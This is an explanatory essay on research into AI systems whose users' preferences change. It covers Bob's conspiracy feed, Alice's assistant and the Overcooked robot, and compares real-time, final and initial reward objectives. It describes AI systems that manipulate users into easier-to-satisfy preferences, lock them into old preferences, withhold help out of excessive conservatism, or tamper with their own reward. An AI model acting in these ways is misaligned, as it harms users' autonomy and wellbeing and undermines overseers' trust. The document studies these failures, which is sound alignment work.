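# Whose preferences over time should an AI count? Manipulation, lock-in and excessive conservatism as results of the choice

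## What has to be decided when the people an AI serves change their minds?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people want them to. Most current methods represent what people want with a reward function, a rule that gives each thing the AI might do a number for how a person evaluates it. Engineers estimate this rule from people's ratings, choices or clicks, then train the AI to score highly on it. But people's wants change, over years and sometimes within an afternoon, and an AI that someone talks to every day can help change them. A designer therefore has to decide which of a person's evaluations, earlier or later, the AI should try to satisfy.

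*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a user called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. The assistant could be seen as helping Alice if it refuses, because that serves her original goal, or if it complies, because that respects her current choice as an adult.

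A convention could settle which of Alice's instructions the AI should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, contains a "chain of command" for prioritising and reconciling instructions. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, when instructions have equal authority, explicit ones outrank implicit ones, and after that later ones outrank earlier ones. Both of Alice's instructions are explicit and both come from the user, so she would get her fast food. This is a sensible default, since someone who asks for Italian and then for Thai wants Thai. But Alice foresaw her later request and asked for help in resisting it, and an AI that always favours the latest message can't give her that help.

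In a harder version of the example, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out in training to produce more satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits. The assistant therefore soothes her and supports her routine unhealthy eating. Alice ends up sincerely content and endorses everything the assistant did, although at the start she would have found the outcome horrifying and called it manipulation. Ranking later instructions over earlier ones doesn't solve this, because the assistant helped create the later preference. Combining one person's wishes at different times resembles combining different people's wishes, as Carroll and colleagues note, with the added difficulty that the AI can change the wishes it is supposed to combine.

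### Why a fixed reward function leaves the case open

The most common way to train chatbots on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Most pipelines train a single reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026).

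*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) sets out the statistics behind this. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $a'$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(a \succ a') = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula does not include time. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, relies on an implicit reward that also leaves time out. If someone changed their mind between two comparisons, the fit treats the disagreement as label noise, as if one of the answers were a mistake.

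Suppose Alice compares a salad with a burger ten times, choosing the salad all five times in January and the burger all five times in June. The best single fit to all ten choices gives each meal a probability of one half, which makes their rewards equal. The fitted model therefore represents Alice as indifferent between the two, although she never was.

Personalisation helps less than one might hope. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes methods that aim permanently at a fixed set of values from assistants that aim at whatever preferences they currently infer in the user. An assistant of the second kind would follow Alice's preference from the salad to the burger, but would have no account of how it changed. This matters because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues, a system that only tracks satisfaction cannot distinguish respecting people's agency from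 gaining their compliance by shaping what they want.

Practitioners already know this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that preferences constantly drift, and that modelling reduces them, at best, to a single scalar function. Better statistics could model Alice's January and June preferences separately, but someone would still have to decide which ones the assistant should serve.

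### Two decisions inside "time scope"

The question of how long-term an AI's view of its user should be combines two separate decisions. One is which moments' preferences to judge by. The other is the planning horizon, the number of future steps whose reward the AI takes into account.

How far ahead an AI plans is a separate choice from which of a person's preferences, earlier or later, it uses to judge the results. An AI can plan ten years ahead and score every year by what Alice wanted on the first day. It can also plan a single meal ahead and score the meal by what she thinks after eating it. Changing the horizon doesn't settle whether her earlier or later preferences count. So a developer who promises to "optimise for users' long-term interests" may have specified only a horizon.

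The horizon can mean either the length of a whole interaction, planned once at the start, or how far the AI looks ahead each time it replans. Carroll and colleagues point out that the difference matters for an AI that judges everything by the person's initial preferences. If the assistant replans every morning, it treats Alice's preferences that morning as her initial ones. The arithmetic below takes the horizon to be the whole interaction.

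### The model, in words and symbols

The standard model of sequential decisions in AI is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ that the world can be in, a set of actions $A$, and a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state once the AI has acted in the current one. A reward function $R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ scores each step. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, and with a horizon of $H$ steps the best policy is the one with the highest expected total:

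$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

There is one $R$, and it belongs to nobody in particular. For a game with a scoreboard that is fine.

The dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) of Carroll and colleagues adds a changeable person to this picture. It introduces a set $\Theta$ of what they call cognitive states. Each cognitive state $\theta$, or "self" for short, stands for everything in the person at a given moment that affects their evaluations: preferences, beliefs, emotions. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so the AI's action can alter the next self as well as the next state of the world. A family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each self, replaces the single $R$.

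A self can score moments that it will not live through. On day one, Alice has a view about what the assistant should do on day 300, when she may want something else, and $R_{\theta_0}$ can record that view. Several selves can therefore score the same step, and their scores may conflict. An objective determines which scores count. It is a function $U(\xi)$ that scores a whole course of events $\xi$, including all its states, selves and actions.

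Once a designer has picked $U$, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. Carroll and colleagues prove this by including the full history so far in each state and assigning the whole score at the end. The proof holds for every $U$, however bad, so it doesn't help the designer choose one. Including the self in the state of the world doesn't help either, since someone must still specify whose score applies at each step.

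### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the simplest case where a person's selves conflict, an AI can either show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. The external world stays the same, but Bob can be "natural" or "influenced", and the AI's latest action alone determines which he will be next.

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
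| Influenced Bob's score | −100 | 100 |
| Bob at the next step | natural | influenced |

Each row of scores covers every step, whether Bob is in his natural or influenced state at the time. Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even at times when he has become a believer, and influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he later stops believing. Carroll and colleagues chose numbers that seemed plausible as answers Bob might give if asked, in each condition, to score every possible step. A man who despises conspiracy theorists could well object most strongly to being shown the theories after he has become a believer.

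Because the scores depend only on the action, all that matters to either Bob is how often the AI shows him the material. If it does so $k$ times in $H$ steps, natural Bob's total is

$$10(H-k) - 100k = 10H - 110k$$

and influenced Bob's total is

$$100k - 100(H-k) = 200k - 100H.$$

Each showing costs natural Bob 110 and gains influenced Bob 200. Over three steps the possibilities are these:

| Times shown | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
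|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −300 |
| 1 | −80 | −100 |
| 2 | −190 | 100 |
| 3 | −300 | 300 |

For any number of steps, the best policy for natural Bob is to do nothing throughout, and the best policy for influenced Bob is to show conspiracies throughout. Tossing a coin at each step doesn't help, since it only averages the rows, and for each Bob that average is worse than his best row.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to the preferences of every self the person could have. Formally, no single $\pi$ maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})]$ for every $\theta$ in $\Theta$. The definition covers only reachable selves, those that at least one policy would bring about with nonzero probability. The preferences of a perfectly informed, endlessly patient Bob therefore count only if the AI could produce him.

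The ambiguity does not depend on the size of the numbers. If we divided every score in influenced Bob's row by a thousand, he and natural Bob would still prefer opposite policies. Size starts to matter once an objective adds the two Bobs' scores together, because that assumes they use a common scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether different selves do. The order of the scores within each row does matter. If influenced Bob also scored conspiracies below inaction, doing nothing would be best for both selves and there would be no conflict to resolve.

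Most readers will side with natural Bob anyway, and the story gives them reason to, since it involves conspiracy theories and labels one of the two Bobs "natural". The table of scores gives no such reason, so a designer who wants natural Bob to prevail has to add that judgement separately.

### Influence, and three ways to go wrong

Judging whether an AI influenced someone requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. Suppose Bob starts as his natural self and there are three steps. Under inaction, the sequence of selves is natural, natural, natural. If the AI shows him conspiracies every time, it is natural, influenced, influenced. A policy influences the person's reward function if it makes the probabilities of such sequences differ from those under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy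 under it influences the reward function, so there is no incentive if even one best policy does not.

The definition of an influence incentive does not require intent. If an AI earns its score only by acting at random, and this happens to unsettle the person, the objective counts as creating an influence incentive, even though unsettling the person does not raise the score. Some earlier definitions would class this as an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are reliably less harmful than influence that raises the score.

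The definition of an influence incentive also does not imply that the influence is harmful. A tutoring system or therapy chatbot that left its users unchanged would have failed. An influence incentive is a reason to examine the influence closely, but whether that influence is objectionable is a separate judgement.

Inaction is the hardest part of the framework to define, because a news feed always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction because a feed based on upvotes would show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

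With that caveat, the vocabulary is enough to define three failures.

The AI may change people so that they are easier to satisfy. For example, the assistant that soothes away Alice's concern for her health makes her readier to give high scores, although she did not want to change in this way beforehand.

Lock-in is the failure in which an AI keeps a person or a society from leaving behind preferences they would otherwise have outgrown. The term comes from discussions of advanced AI freezing the values of whole societies, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person over the course of an interaction. Suppose Alice's health recovered and she was on course to relax her rule. The assistant would be locking her in if it kept stirring up her old fears so that she never did. Refusing her a burger isn't lock-in by itself, because she may go on wanting it and buy it elsewhere.

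Excessive conservatism means withholding help that people would value, because almost any action might influence someone. For example, an overly conservative assistant won't suggest a new recipe to Alice because she might come to like it.

Easing Alice out of her resolution and locking her into it both move her off the path she would have taken without the AI, while an excessively conservative assistant keeps her close to that path. These failures are hard to avoid together because the obvious protection against unwanted influence is to stay close to what would happen if the AI did nothing, and an assistant that stays close enough is useless. Roughly, judging the AI's actions by a person's later preferences risks manipulation, judging them by the earliest preferences risks lock-in, and forbidding influence risks excessive conservatism.

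The model is also limited in that its reward functions score states and actions but don't separately score the change from one self to another. Natural Bob can object to the AI showing him conspiracy theories, but he can't directly object to becoming a person who enjoys them. Preferences about which preferences to have, or how they may change, are called meta-preferences, and Alice's original instruction comes close to being one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes explicitly.

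### What counts as a change of reward

When Alice asks for fast food, her values may have changed, or she may just be hungry. She may also have come to believe, perhaps because the assistant told her, that the risk to her health is small. A friend would want to know which explanation is right before deciding what to do. The dynamic-reward model can represent all three as a change in $\theta$.

This follows from how Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function, which is whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning technique would output when applied to the person in their current condition. Such techniques pick up more than settled preferences. They may infer from people's clicks that they prefer clickbait, or from a weak chess player's moves that the player is trying to lose. Someone who has just eaten breakfast doesn't want another, and a learned reward function may register that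 as a new preference.

According to the paper, changes of belief and passing appetites generally shouldn't count as changes of reward, but they are included because designers have no dependable way to separate them out. The standard techniques assume that people choose with full information and err only in a simple random pattern, which is plainly false. Earlier theoretical work showed that recovering both a person's biases and their real wants from behaviour is impossible in general. The alternative is to put people into a condition where their feedback would be free of error, but philosophers who have tried to describe that condition end up demanding something like omniscience. Any remaining gap between what a person truly wants and what the technique learns will look to the AI like a changing preference. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people's moral preferences over time,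 lends this some support by finding that methods based on people's choices are poorly equipped to work out how and why those preferences change.

This is a persuasive description of what designers will have to work with, but in the model a mistake about facts can look like a clash of values. If influenced Bob enjoys conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true, correcting him might bring the two Bobs into agreement and remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues mention a remedy of this kind, in which every step is scored as the person would score it with correct beliefs, so that the AI gains nothing by deceiving them. But that also gives authority to a particular version of the person who may never exist, and somebody has to decide which of Bob's beliefs are incorrect.

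## Why would an AI that aims at people's satisfaction try to change them?

An AI can make someone more satisfied by doing more of what they want, or by getting them to want what it already does. An instruction to maximise satisfaction doesn't favour either route, so an AI that optimises well will change the person if that produces more total satisfaction.

How easily this happens depends on whether "satisfaction" means how people rate each moment as they live through it or how they rate the whole experience afterwards. Carroll and colleagues define an objective for each.

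### Rating the moment and rating in hindsight

Real-time reward judges each moment by the self the person has at that moment:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is best placed to say how good it is. If Alice enjoys her lunch on Tuesday, it seems odd to rate it lower because she disapproved of it on Monday. Real-time reward is also convenient, since an app can log clicks and ratings as they happen.

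Final reward judges the whole course of events by the self the person has at the end:

$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the self that exists after the AI's last action, and it scores every step, including those that came before it existed. The argument for this objective is that people judge better in hindsight. Someone who has finished a difficult course knows whether the hard weeks were worth it, which they couldn't have known in the second week. People's wants generally become more refined over time, so the latest judgement ought to be the best informed.

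Roughly, recommender systems resemble real-time reward and RLHF resembles final reward, a comparison that *Constructive Alignment* repeats. Both arguments are reasonable as long as the AI can't affect the person who judges.

### How changing Bob pays

Bob, the user who might become a conspiracy theorist, starts as his natural self. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy theories at every step. Natural Bob scores the first showing at −100. Influenced Bob then scores each of the remaining $H-1$ showings at 100, so the real-time total is

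$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200.$$

Doing nothing earns 10 per step, or $10H$ over $H$ steps. Influence earns more when $100H - 200 > 10H$. This simplifies to $H > 20/9$, or about 2.2, so at least three steps are needed.

| Steps | Show conspiracies every time | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

With three or more steps, no mixed schedule does better than constant influence. Each step of delay before the first showing loses 90 points. A later pause is worse, because influenced Bob scores the pause at −100, then natural Bob returns and scores the next showing at −100 too.

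Compared with leaving Bob alone, the first showing loses 110 points and each later one gains 90, so two later showings are enough to outweigh the initial loss.

Natural Bob would score each step of the ten-step version −100, for a total of −1,000. Only the first −100 enters the real-time sum, because from the second step onwards the AI has turned him into a believer, and the believer's scores are used instead. The objective doesn't count natural Bob's objection to the last nine steps, although it is as strong as his objection to the first.

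An AI doesn't need a theory of persuasion to discover that changing people's preferences can increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that the way a user's preferences develop is part of the environment that affects the reward. A system that tries many sequences of recommendations and repeats the ones that scored well can learn to influence that development, even if nobody told it that preferences change.

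Over a long enough interaction, the result holds even if influenced Bob is only slightly more pleased with his theories than natural Bob was with peace and quiet. Suppose he scores each showing at $x$ instead of 100. The total for constant influence is then $-100 + x(H-1)$. If $x$ is 20, constant influence has the higher total from 13 steps on, and if $x$ is 11, from 112 steps on. If $x$ is 10 or below, it never does. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a class of cases in which the influence can't be undone.

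Final reward makes influence easier still, because it removes the initial loss of reward. If the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, he ends up influenced and, looking back, gives that step a score of 100. If it does nothing, he ends up natural and gives the step 10. Over $H$ steps, influencing Bob earns $100H$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, and natural Bob's objections to being influenced never count. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "carte blanche" for influence.

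The mechanism in Bob's case can also work without sinister content. Carroll and colleagues describe a thought experiment based on the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, in which a robot and a person make soup. Each soup is worth 25 points and takes three deliveries of onions and one delivery on a plate. The person also gets up to one point of enjoyment from each delivery, depending on how much they like that job, and doing a job makes them like it more.

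Suppose the person starts out enjoying only the plates. They get one extra point per soup, while someone who enjoyed only the onions would get three. Under either objective, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and carries onions instead. The robot can change the person's preferences this way without lying, because carrying onions makes the person like them more. In the model, one onion delivery raises that liking from 0 to 0.5, and three raise it to 0.875.

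### When every self objects

Maximizing real-time reward can mean acting against what a person wants even when their selves don't conflict, as Bob's do. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the two selves agree, yet the objective favors something neither wants. So the problem isn't only that real-time reward may favor the wrong self when the two disagree.

The set-up is the same as Bob's, and only the scores differ:

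| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self's score | 5 | 0 |
| Influenced self's score | 25 | 20 |

Each self prefers inaction by five points at every step. There is no normative ambiguity here, since doing nothing throughout is the best policy for both. Over ten steps, four possible policies give these totals:

| What the AI does | Original self's total | Influenced self's total | Real-time reward | Final reward |
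|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing throughout | 50 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Influences nine times, then nothing | 5 | 205 | 185 | 5 |
| Influences throughout | 0 | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| Nothing nine times, then influences once | 45 | 245 | 45 | 245 |

The original self and the influenced self both rank the top row first, but the second row has the higher total real-time reward, 185 against the top row's 50. In the second row, the original self gives the first step 0, and the influenced self gives each of the next eight steps 20 and the final moment of inaction 25.

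The bottom row scores highest under final reward. The AI leaves the person alone until the last step, then changes them just before they look back. The influenced self gives the first nine steps 25 each and the last one 20. The total rises from 50 to 245, although the person's experience has barely changed.

All of this comes from the 20-point gap between the two rows of scores. Suppose we subtract 20 from every score the influenced self reports, so that it gives inaction 5 and influence 0. It still prefers inaction by the same margin, but an AI maximizing either real-time reward or final reward would now do nothing. These objectives reward the AI for turning people into selves that report higher scores, even when none of the selves involved welcomes the change.

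*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) had already reported a similar result for AI systems that act while still learning what people want. It calls the learning process "riggable" if the AI can push it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. If the process is riggable, the AI may follow a policy that is certain to do worse by every reward function it is learning about. In that paper, the AI influences what it learns about the person, whereas in the ten-step example it changes the person. In both cases, an AI that can shift the standard it is optimising for may score better by the shifted standard while doing worse by every fixed one.

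### But what if the numbers are right?

A defender of real-time reward can accept the arithmetic above. If the scores are accurate, Bob is upset once and then delighted nine times, and the person in the ten-step example spends most of the time at 20 instead of 5. We accept similar trade-offs elsewhere. Alice might hate her first evening of cooking for herself and love all the later ones, and few people would blame an assistant for getting her through the first. The defender can say that Bob's case looks bad only because most of us don't believe a conspiracy theorist is that happy, and that it would be kind to turn Bob into one if he really would be.

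Carroll and colleagues reply that the argument needs two contested assumptions. The first is that reward adds up over time, so that ten days are worth the sum of their individual values. The second is that the scores of different selves are comparable, so that a 100 from influenced Bob is ten times as good as a 10 from natural Bob.

Additivity means that the order of good and bad days doesn't matter. Suppose one person climbs out of misery into contentment and another slides from contentment into misery, with the same daily scores in reverse. Their totals are equal, yet many people would much rather be the first person. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosophers Derek Parfit and James Griffin on this dispute. But it gives little reason to prefer the paper's other objectives to real-time reward, because all of them, including the paper's own proposals, also sum rewards.

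These examples depend more on the scores of different selves being comparable. A single self can rank policies without comparability, as both selves did in the ten-step case, but adding up scores from both selves requires it. Final reward also requires it because, although only one self scores any given course of events, the AI is choosing between courses that end in different selves.

Even if selves are comparable in principle, common methods can't compare them. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 20 to both of the influenced self's scores doesn't change any predicted choice. A designer who fitted the model to each self's choices separately therefore couldn't tell whether the influenced self's scores should be 25 and 20 or 5 and 0. Maximizing real-time reward would lead to opposite actions in the two cases.

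The size of the differences is hardly more trustworthy, because the model infers a large difference in reward when someone chooses very consistently. A Bob who always makes the same choice will get extreme scores whether or not he is enjoying himself. Star ratings do record a level, but the level also depends on how generous the rater is, so an AI could raise it by making people more generous raters.

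Natural Bob can't secure protection by lowering his score of −100, because influenced Bob can raise his own scores in response. Carroll and colleagues compare this problem to strategic voting. If natural Bob dreads becoming a believer, his objection should arguably grow with the length of time he would spend as one. Over ten steps, a score of −801 for the first showing would protect him, since the influence policy would then total 99 against 100 for inaction. But if influenced Bob raises his score for each showing from 100 to 101, the total becomes 108 and influence wins again. Natural Bob then has to go to −810, and so on without end. Influenced Bob also has an advantage because he scores nine steps and natural Bob scores one, so natural Bob must lower his score by nine points to cancel each point that influenced Bob adds to his score for each showing.

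This matters even if Bob is honest, because a designer who receives a score of −801 has no obvious way to tell whether it reflects real dread or an attempt to win the count.

Both assumptions have defenders. Hedonists, who hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain, accept them because they think an hour of pleasure is worth the same whenever it comes and whichever self has it. Some economists accept them too, since the textbook model of choice over time adds up utility period by period, usually with a discount for later periods. On this view, exaggeration is a problem with questionnaires, and people couldn't gain influence by exaggerating if we measured how they feel instead. Refusing all comparisons between selves would also mean we could no longer say that a painful treatment is worth the years of comfort that follow it, except by asking one self and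 ignoring the others.

This seems to me a respectable theory of welfare but a weak defence of the training objective. The scores the AI adds up are evaluations, which mix people's preferences, beliefs and moods. Influenced Bob's score of 100 measures how strongly he approves of the AI showing him conspiracy theories, which may have little to do with how he feels while watching them. Hedonists have no more reason than anyone else to add up such scores. If someone built a reliable measure of how people feel, hedonists could still argue for real-time reward, but they would have to accept that an AI may change people against the wishes of every self they have.

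Carroll and colleagues reject that last step. They grant that the ten-step example could cast doubt on whether agreement among a person's selves settles the matter, and that perhaps the AI should move the person to a self with higher reward anyway. But they argue that people should make such trade-offs between their selves on their own, and that the reward functions should already reflect the result. Overriding the objections of every self seems to fail to respect the person's autonomy. I find this convincing for an assistant that answers to its user, but it is a moral argument that can't be derived from the model's formulas.

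### When influence becomes manipulation

The calculations so far show that the AI has an incentive to influence people's preferences, but this influence need not be harmful. *Constructive Alignment* even holds that influence over preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself. So we need a way to tell which influence counts as manipulation.

In 2023, Micah Carroll, who also led the dynamic-reward paper, and three co-authors found that competing notions of manipulation are based on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Under their definition, which leaves out harm, a system manipulates people when it behaves as though it had an incentive to change them and were acting on that incentive intentionally and covertly. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies these ideas to European law, which prohibits certain "purposefully" manipulative techniques without making clear what the phrase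 covers.

A system has an incentive to change people when changing them helps it score well. This is true in Bob's case, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* gives the example of recommender systems, which may gain from making their users more predictable.

Under this definition, a system doesn't need a mind to have intent, as long as we can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. The definition separates systematic patterns from accidents, so a feed that shows Bob one conspiracy video at random lacks intent. An AI does have it if it accepts the 110-point loss on the first showing because later showings will make up for it. We could test for intent by changing the payoff. The best policy under real-time reward leaves Bob alone when there are two steps and influences him when there are three, so an AI that switched at the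 same point would be behaving as though the influence were part of a plan. Intent is narrower than the influence incentive, which also covers changes that an objective brings about as a side effect.

Influence is covert when the person doesn't realise how the system is trying to change them. The dynamic-reward model doesn't settle whether the AI's influence on Bob is covert, because it scores what the AI does to him and doesn't separately represent what he understands about it. The AI could show Bob the same videos whether or not he knows what the feed is for.

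Many writers treat covertness as central to manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from them. Alice's assistant would meet this definition if it soothed her worries to raise its ratings and she took this for honest medical reassurance. It probably wouldn't if it had told her what it was doing and why.

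But Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* argues that covertness is too strict a requirement, because clear cases of manipulation often lack it. Someone who guilt-trips a friend into staying at a party may fool nobody, and a chatbot that pleads with its users not to log off could work the same way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* says that covertness is a useful proxy, since more of it means more manipulation on average, but that relying on it backfires in some cases. That seems right, and it matters for any rule that relies on disclosure, because a company could announce exactly how its chatbot pressures users and keep doing it.

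If the definition of manipulation leaves out harm, an assistant that secretly steered Alice towards better food would count as manipulative even if her health improved and she was glad of it. Some people will think this is correct, because the assistant bypassed her judgement. Others will want to keep the word for influence that leaves people worse off. Some theories avoid the choice by listing several marks of manipulation, such as harm or damage to autonomy, and counting any influence that has some or all of them. But harm is hard to assess when people's preferences change. The natural and influenced Bobs disagree about whether there was any harm, so whoever applies the test would first have to decide which Bob's view to use.

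Neither real-time reward nor final reward contains a term for secrecy, so an AI that maximises either one has reason to hide its influence only when being noticed would reduce its reward, which is often the case. If natural Bob learned what the first video was for, he might close the app, and the AI would lose the nine scores of 100 that made that video worth showing.

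## Why does counting earlier preferences lock people in, singly or as a society?

Real-time reward and final reward go wrong because the AI can change the person doing the judging. The natural fix is to stop later selves from judging. If nothing Bob thinks tomorrow can change the AI's score, the AI seems to have no reason to interfere with what he thinks.

Carroll and colleagues define two objectives of this kind. Initial reward judges everything by the self the person had at the start:

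$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Privileged reward judges everything by one self, written $\theta^*$, that the designer has picked as the correct one, whether or not the person ever has it:

$$U_{\text{PR}}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Initial reward is the special case of privileged reward in which the designer picks the self the person happens to have on day one. For Alice, the designer could instead pick who she would be without her cognitive biases, or with more knowledge and time to think.

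Either way, the AI adds up the scores of only one self, so it gains nothing by changing someone into a self that gives higher scores. In the ten-step case where both selves prefer inaction but the influenced self scores everything 20 points higher, an AI using initial reward does nothing.

Existing methods can come close to optimizing for the preferences a user has at the start. Suppose a company learns a personal reward model for a user, Charlie, then trains a therapy chatbot over long simulated conversations to score well on that model. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the reward model will reflect this and the chatbot will encourage them, even if he was about to question them.

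### Bob, starting as a believer

If Bob starts as his natural self, an AI using initial reward leaves him alone, which is the result most people want. But suppose he already believes in conspiracy theories when he arrives, perhaps because another website had already persuaded him. His initial self scores each step at 100 if the AI shows him conspiracy theories and −100 if it does nothing. Over ten steps, showing them every time totals 1,000 and doing nothing totals −1,000, so the AI shows them at every step.

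In this model, Bob would have returned to his natural self if the AI had done nothing for one step. The AI therefore keeps him with preferences he would otherwise have left behind, which is what lock-in means.

The AI also undoes any recovery. Suppose that, despite the showings, Bob has a one-in-twenty chance at each step of returning to his natural self. The recovered Bob scores the next showing at −100, but the AI still counts it as 100 because it uses the scores Bob had when he arrived. It therefore shows him the material again, which will probably make him a believer again. Over a long interaction, Bob is his natural self for about one step in twenty, and the AI gives his objections during those steps no weight.

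Privileged reward avoids this lock-in if the designer picks natural Bob as $\theta^*$. But the formula also allows the designer to pick influenced Bob, which produces the same lock-in.

### Why ignoring later preferences doesn't leave them alone

In Bob's case, the AI shows him the material because his initial self wants it shown, and his continued belief is a by-product. But an AI can also have a reason to control what people come to want, even when their later preferences don't count toward its score. People act on those preferences, and their actions change the world that their initial selves are judging.

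The Overcooked thought experiment, in which a robot and a person make soup, illustrates this. Suppose again that the person starts out enjoying only delivering plates. Walking back from a far corner of the kitchen, they notice that they could drop an onion into a pot with almost no effort, which would help the team's score. But delivering one onion would make them like that job more, and they would then prefer to work on the other side of the kitchen, delivering fewer plates. Their initial reward is one point for each plate they deliver and nothing for an onion, so a robot using that reward blocks them from picking up the onion or reaching the pot.

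The robot does this to preserve the person's original tastes, but an AI using initial reward may also have reason to replace them. Carroll and colleagues give a deliberately artificial example, in which a man each day drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He aims for two, drinks one, and scores this at −1. The AI can't make him drink more directly, but it can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which his original self scores at 0 because it is what he wanted. His new self, anxious and still short of its target, scores it at −5. Initial reward counts only the original self's score, so the best policy is to frighten him.

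Their main example of this kind, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, is less contrived. Its subject, Derek, has one greatest ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

Under initial reward, the assistant talks Derek into becoming a poet and then keeps encouraging him to remain one. The self he has become scores each step at −10. The assistant would do the same if that score were −1,000, because only the ambitious Derek's scores enter the sum. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that initial reward can be arbitrarily bad by the standard of real-time reward. Privileged reward has the same defect if the designer picks the ambitious Derek as $\theta^*$.

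A defender of initial reward can reply that Derek knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. People do give up comfort for achievement, and the previous section gave reasons to distrust real-time reward as a measure of how well someone's life is going. Carroll and colleagues grant that real-time reward has limits but think constant unhappiness still matters, especially when it serves a goal the person no longer has. The reply has some force when the unhappiness is −10 a step, but it is a much weaker defence of the objective itself, because no amount of later misery would lead the assistant to stop.

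### Asking people again

An obvious response is to relearn the reward function from time to time. Charlie's chatbot could survey him every month, and the company could retrain it on his new answers.

This works if Charlie has changed his mind between surveys. But an AI that holds someone's preferences in place makes such changes rarer. Suppose that every ten steps the company surveys the Bob who arrived as a believer. In the basic model, which has no spontaneous recoveries, the AI has shown him another video just before each survey, so he is still a believer. He rates showing him a video at 100 and inaction at −100, and the retrained AI keeps showing him videos. Carroll and colleagues point out that once someone is locked in, they may say they prefer to stay that way.

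The company's records would look excellent because they would contain years of stable, repeated endorsement. They would look the same if Bob had settled views of his own. To tell the two cases apart, the company would have to know what he would have wanted if the AI had stopped, and it can't learn that by asking him while the AI continues.

### Replanning with today's preferences

Instead of retraining at intervals, an AI could adopt the person's current preferences every time it plans. Researchers first studied this idea for a slightly different problem, in which an AI interferes with the source of its own reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an AI would have an instrumental goal to interfere, meaning that it can interfere and that doing so would increase its reward. In one hypothetical case, an AI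 that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always gives the maximum.

The remedy they examine is called current-reward-function optimisation. As *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes it, the AI simulates the futures that different policies would lead to and evaluates them all by its current or initial reward function. In the notation used here, an AI that replans at time $t$ looks for the plan with the highest value of

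$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})\right]$$

and takes its first action, then does the same at the next step with $\theta_{t+1}$. The only change from initial reward is that the judging self is today's instead of day one's.

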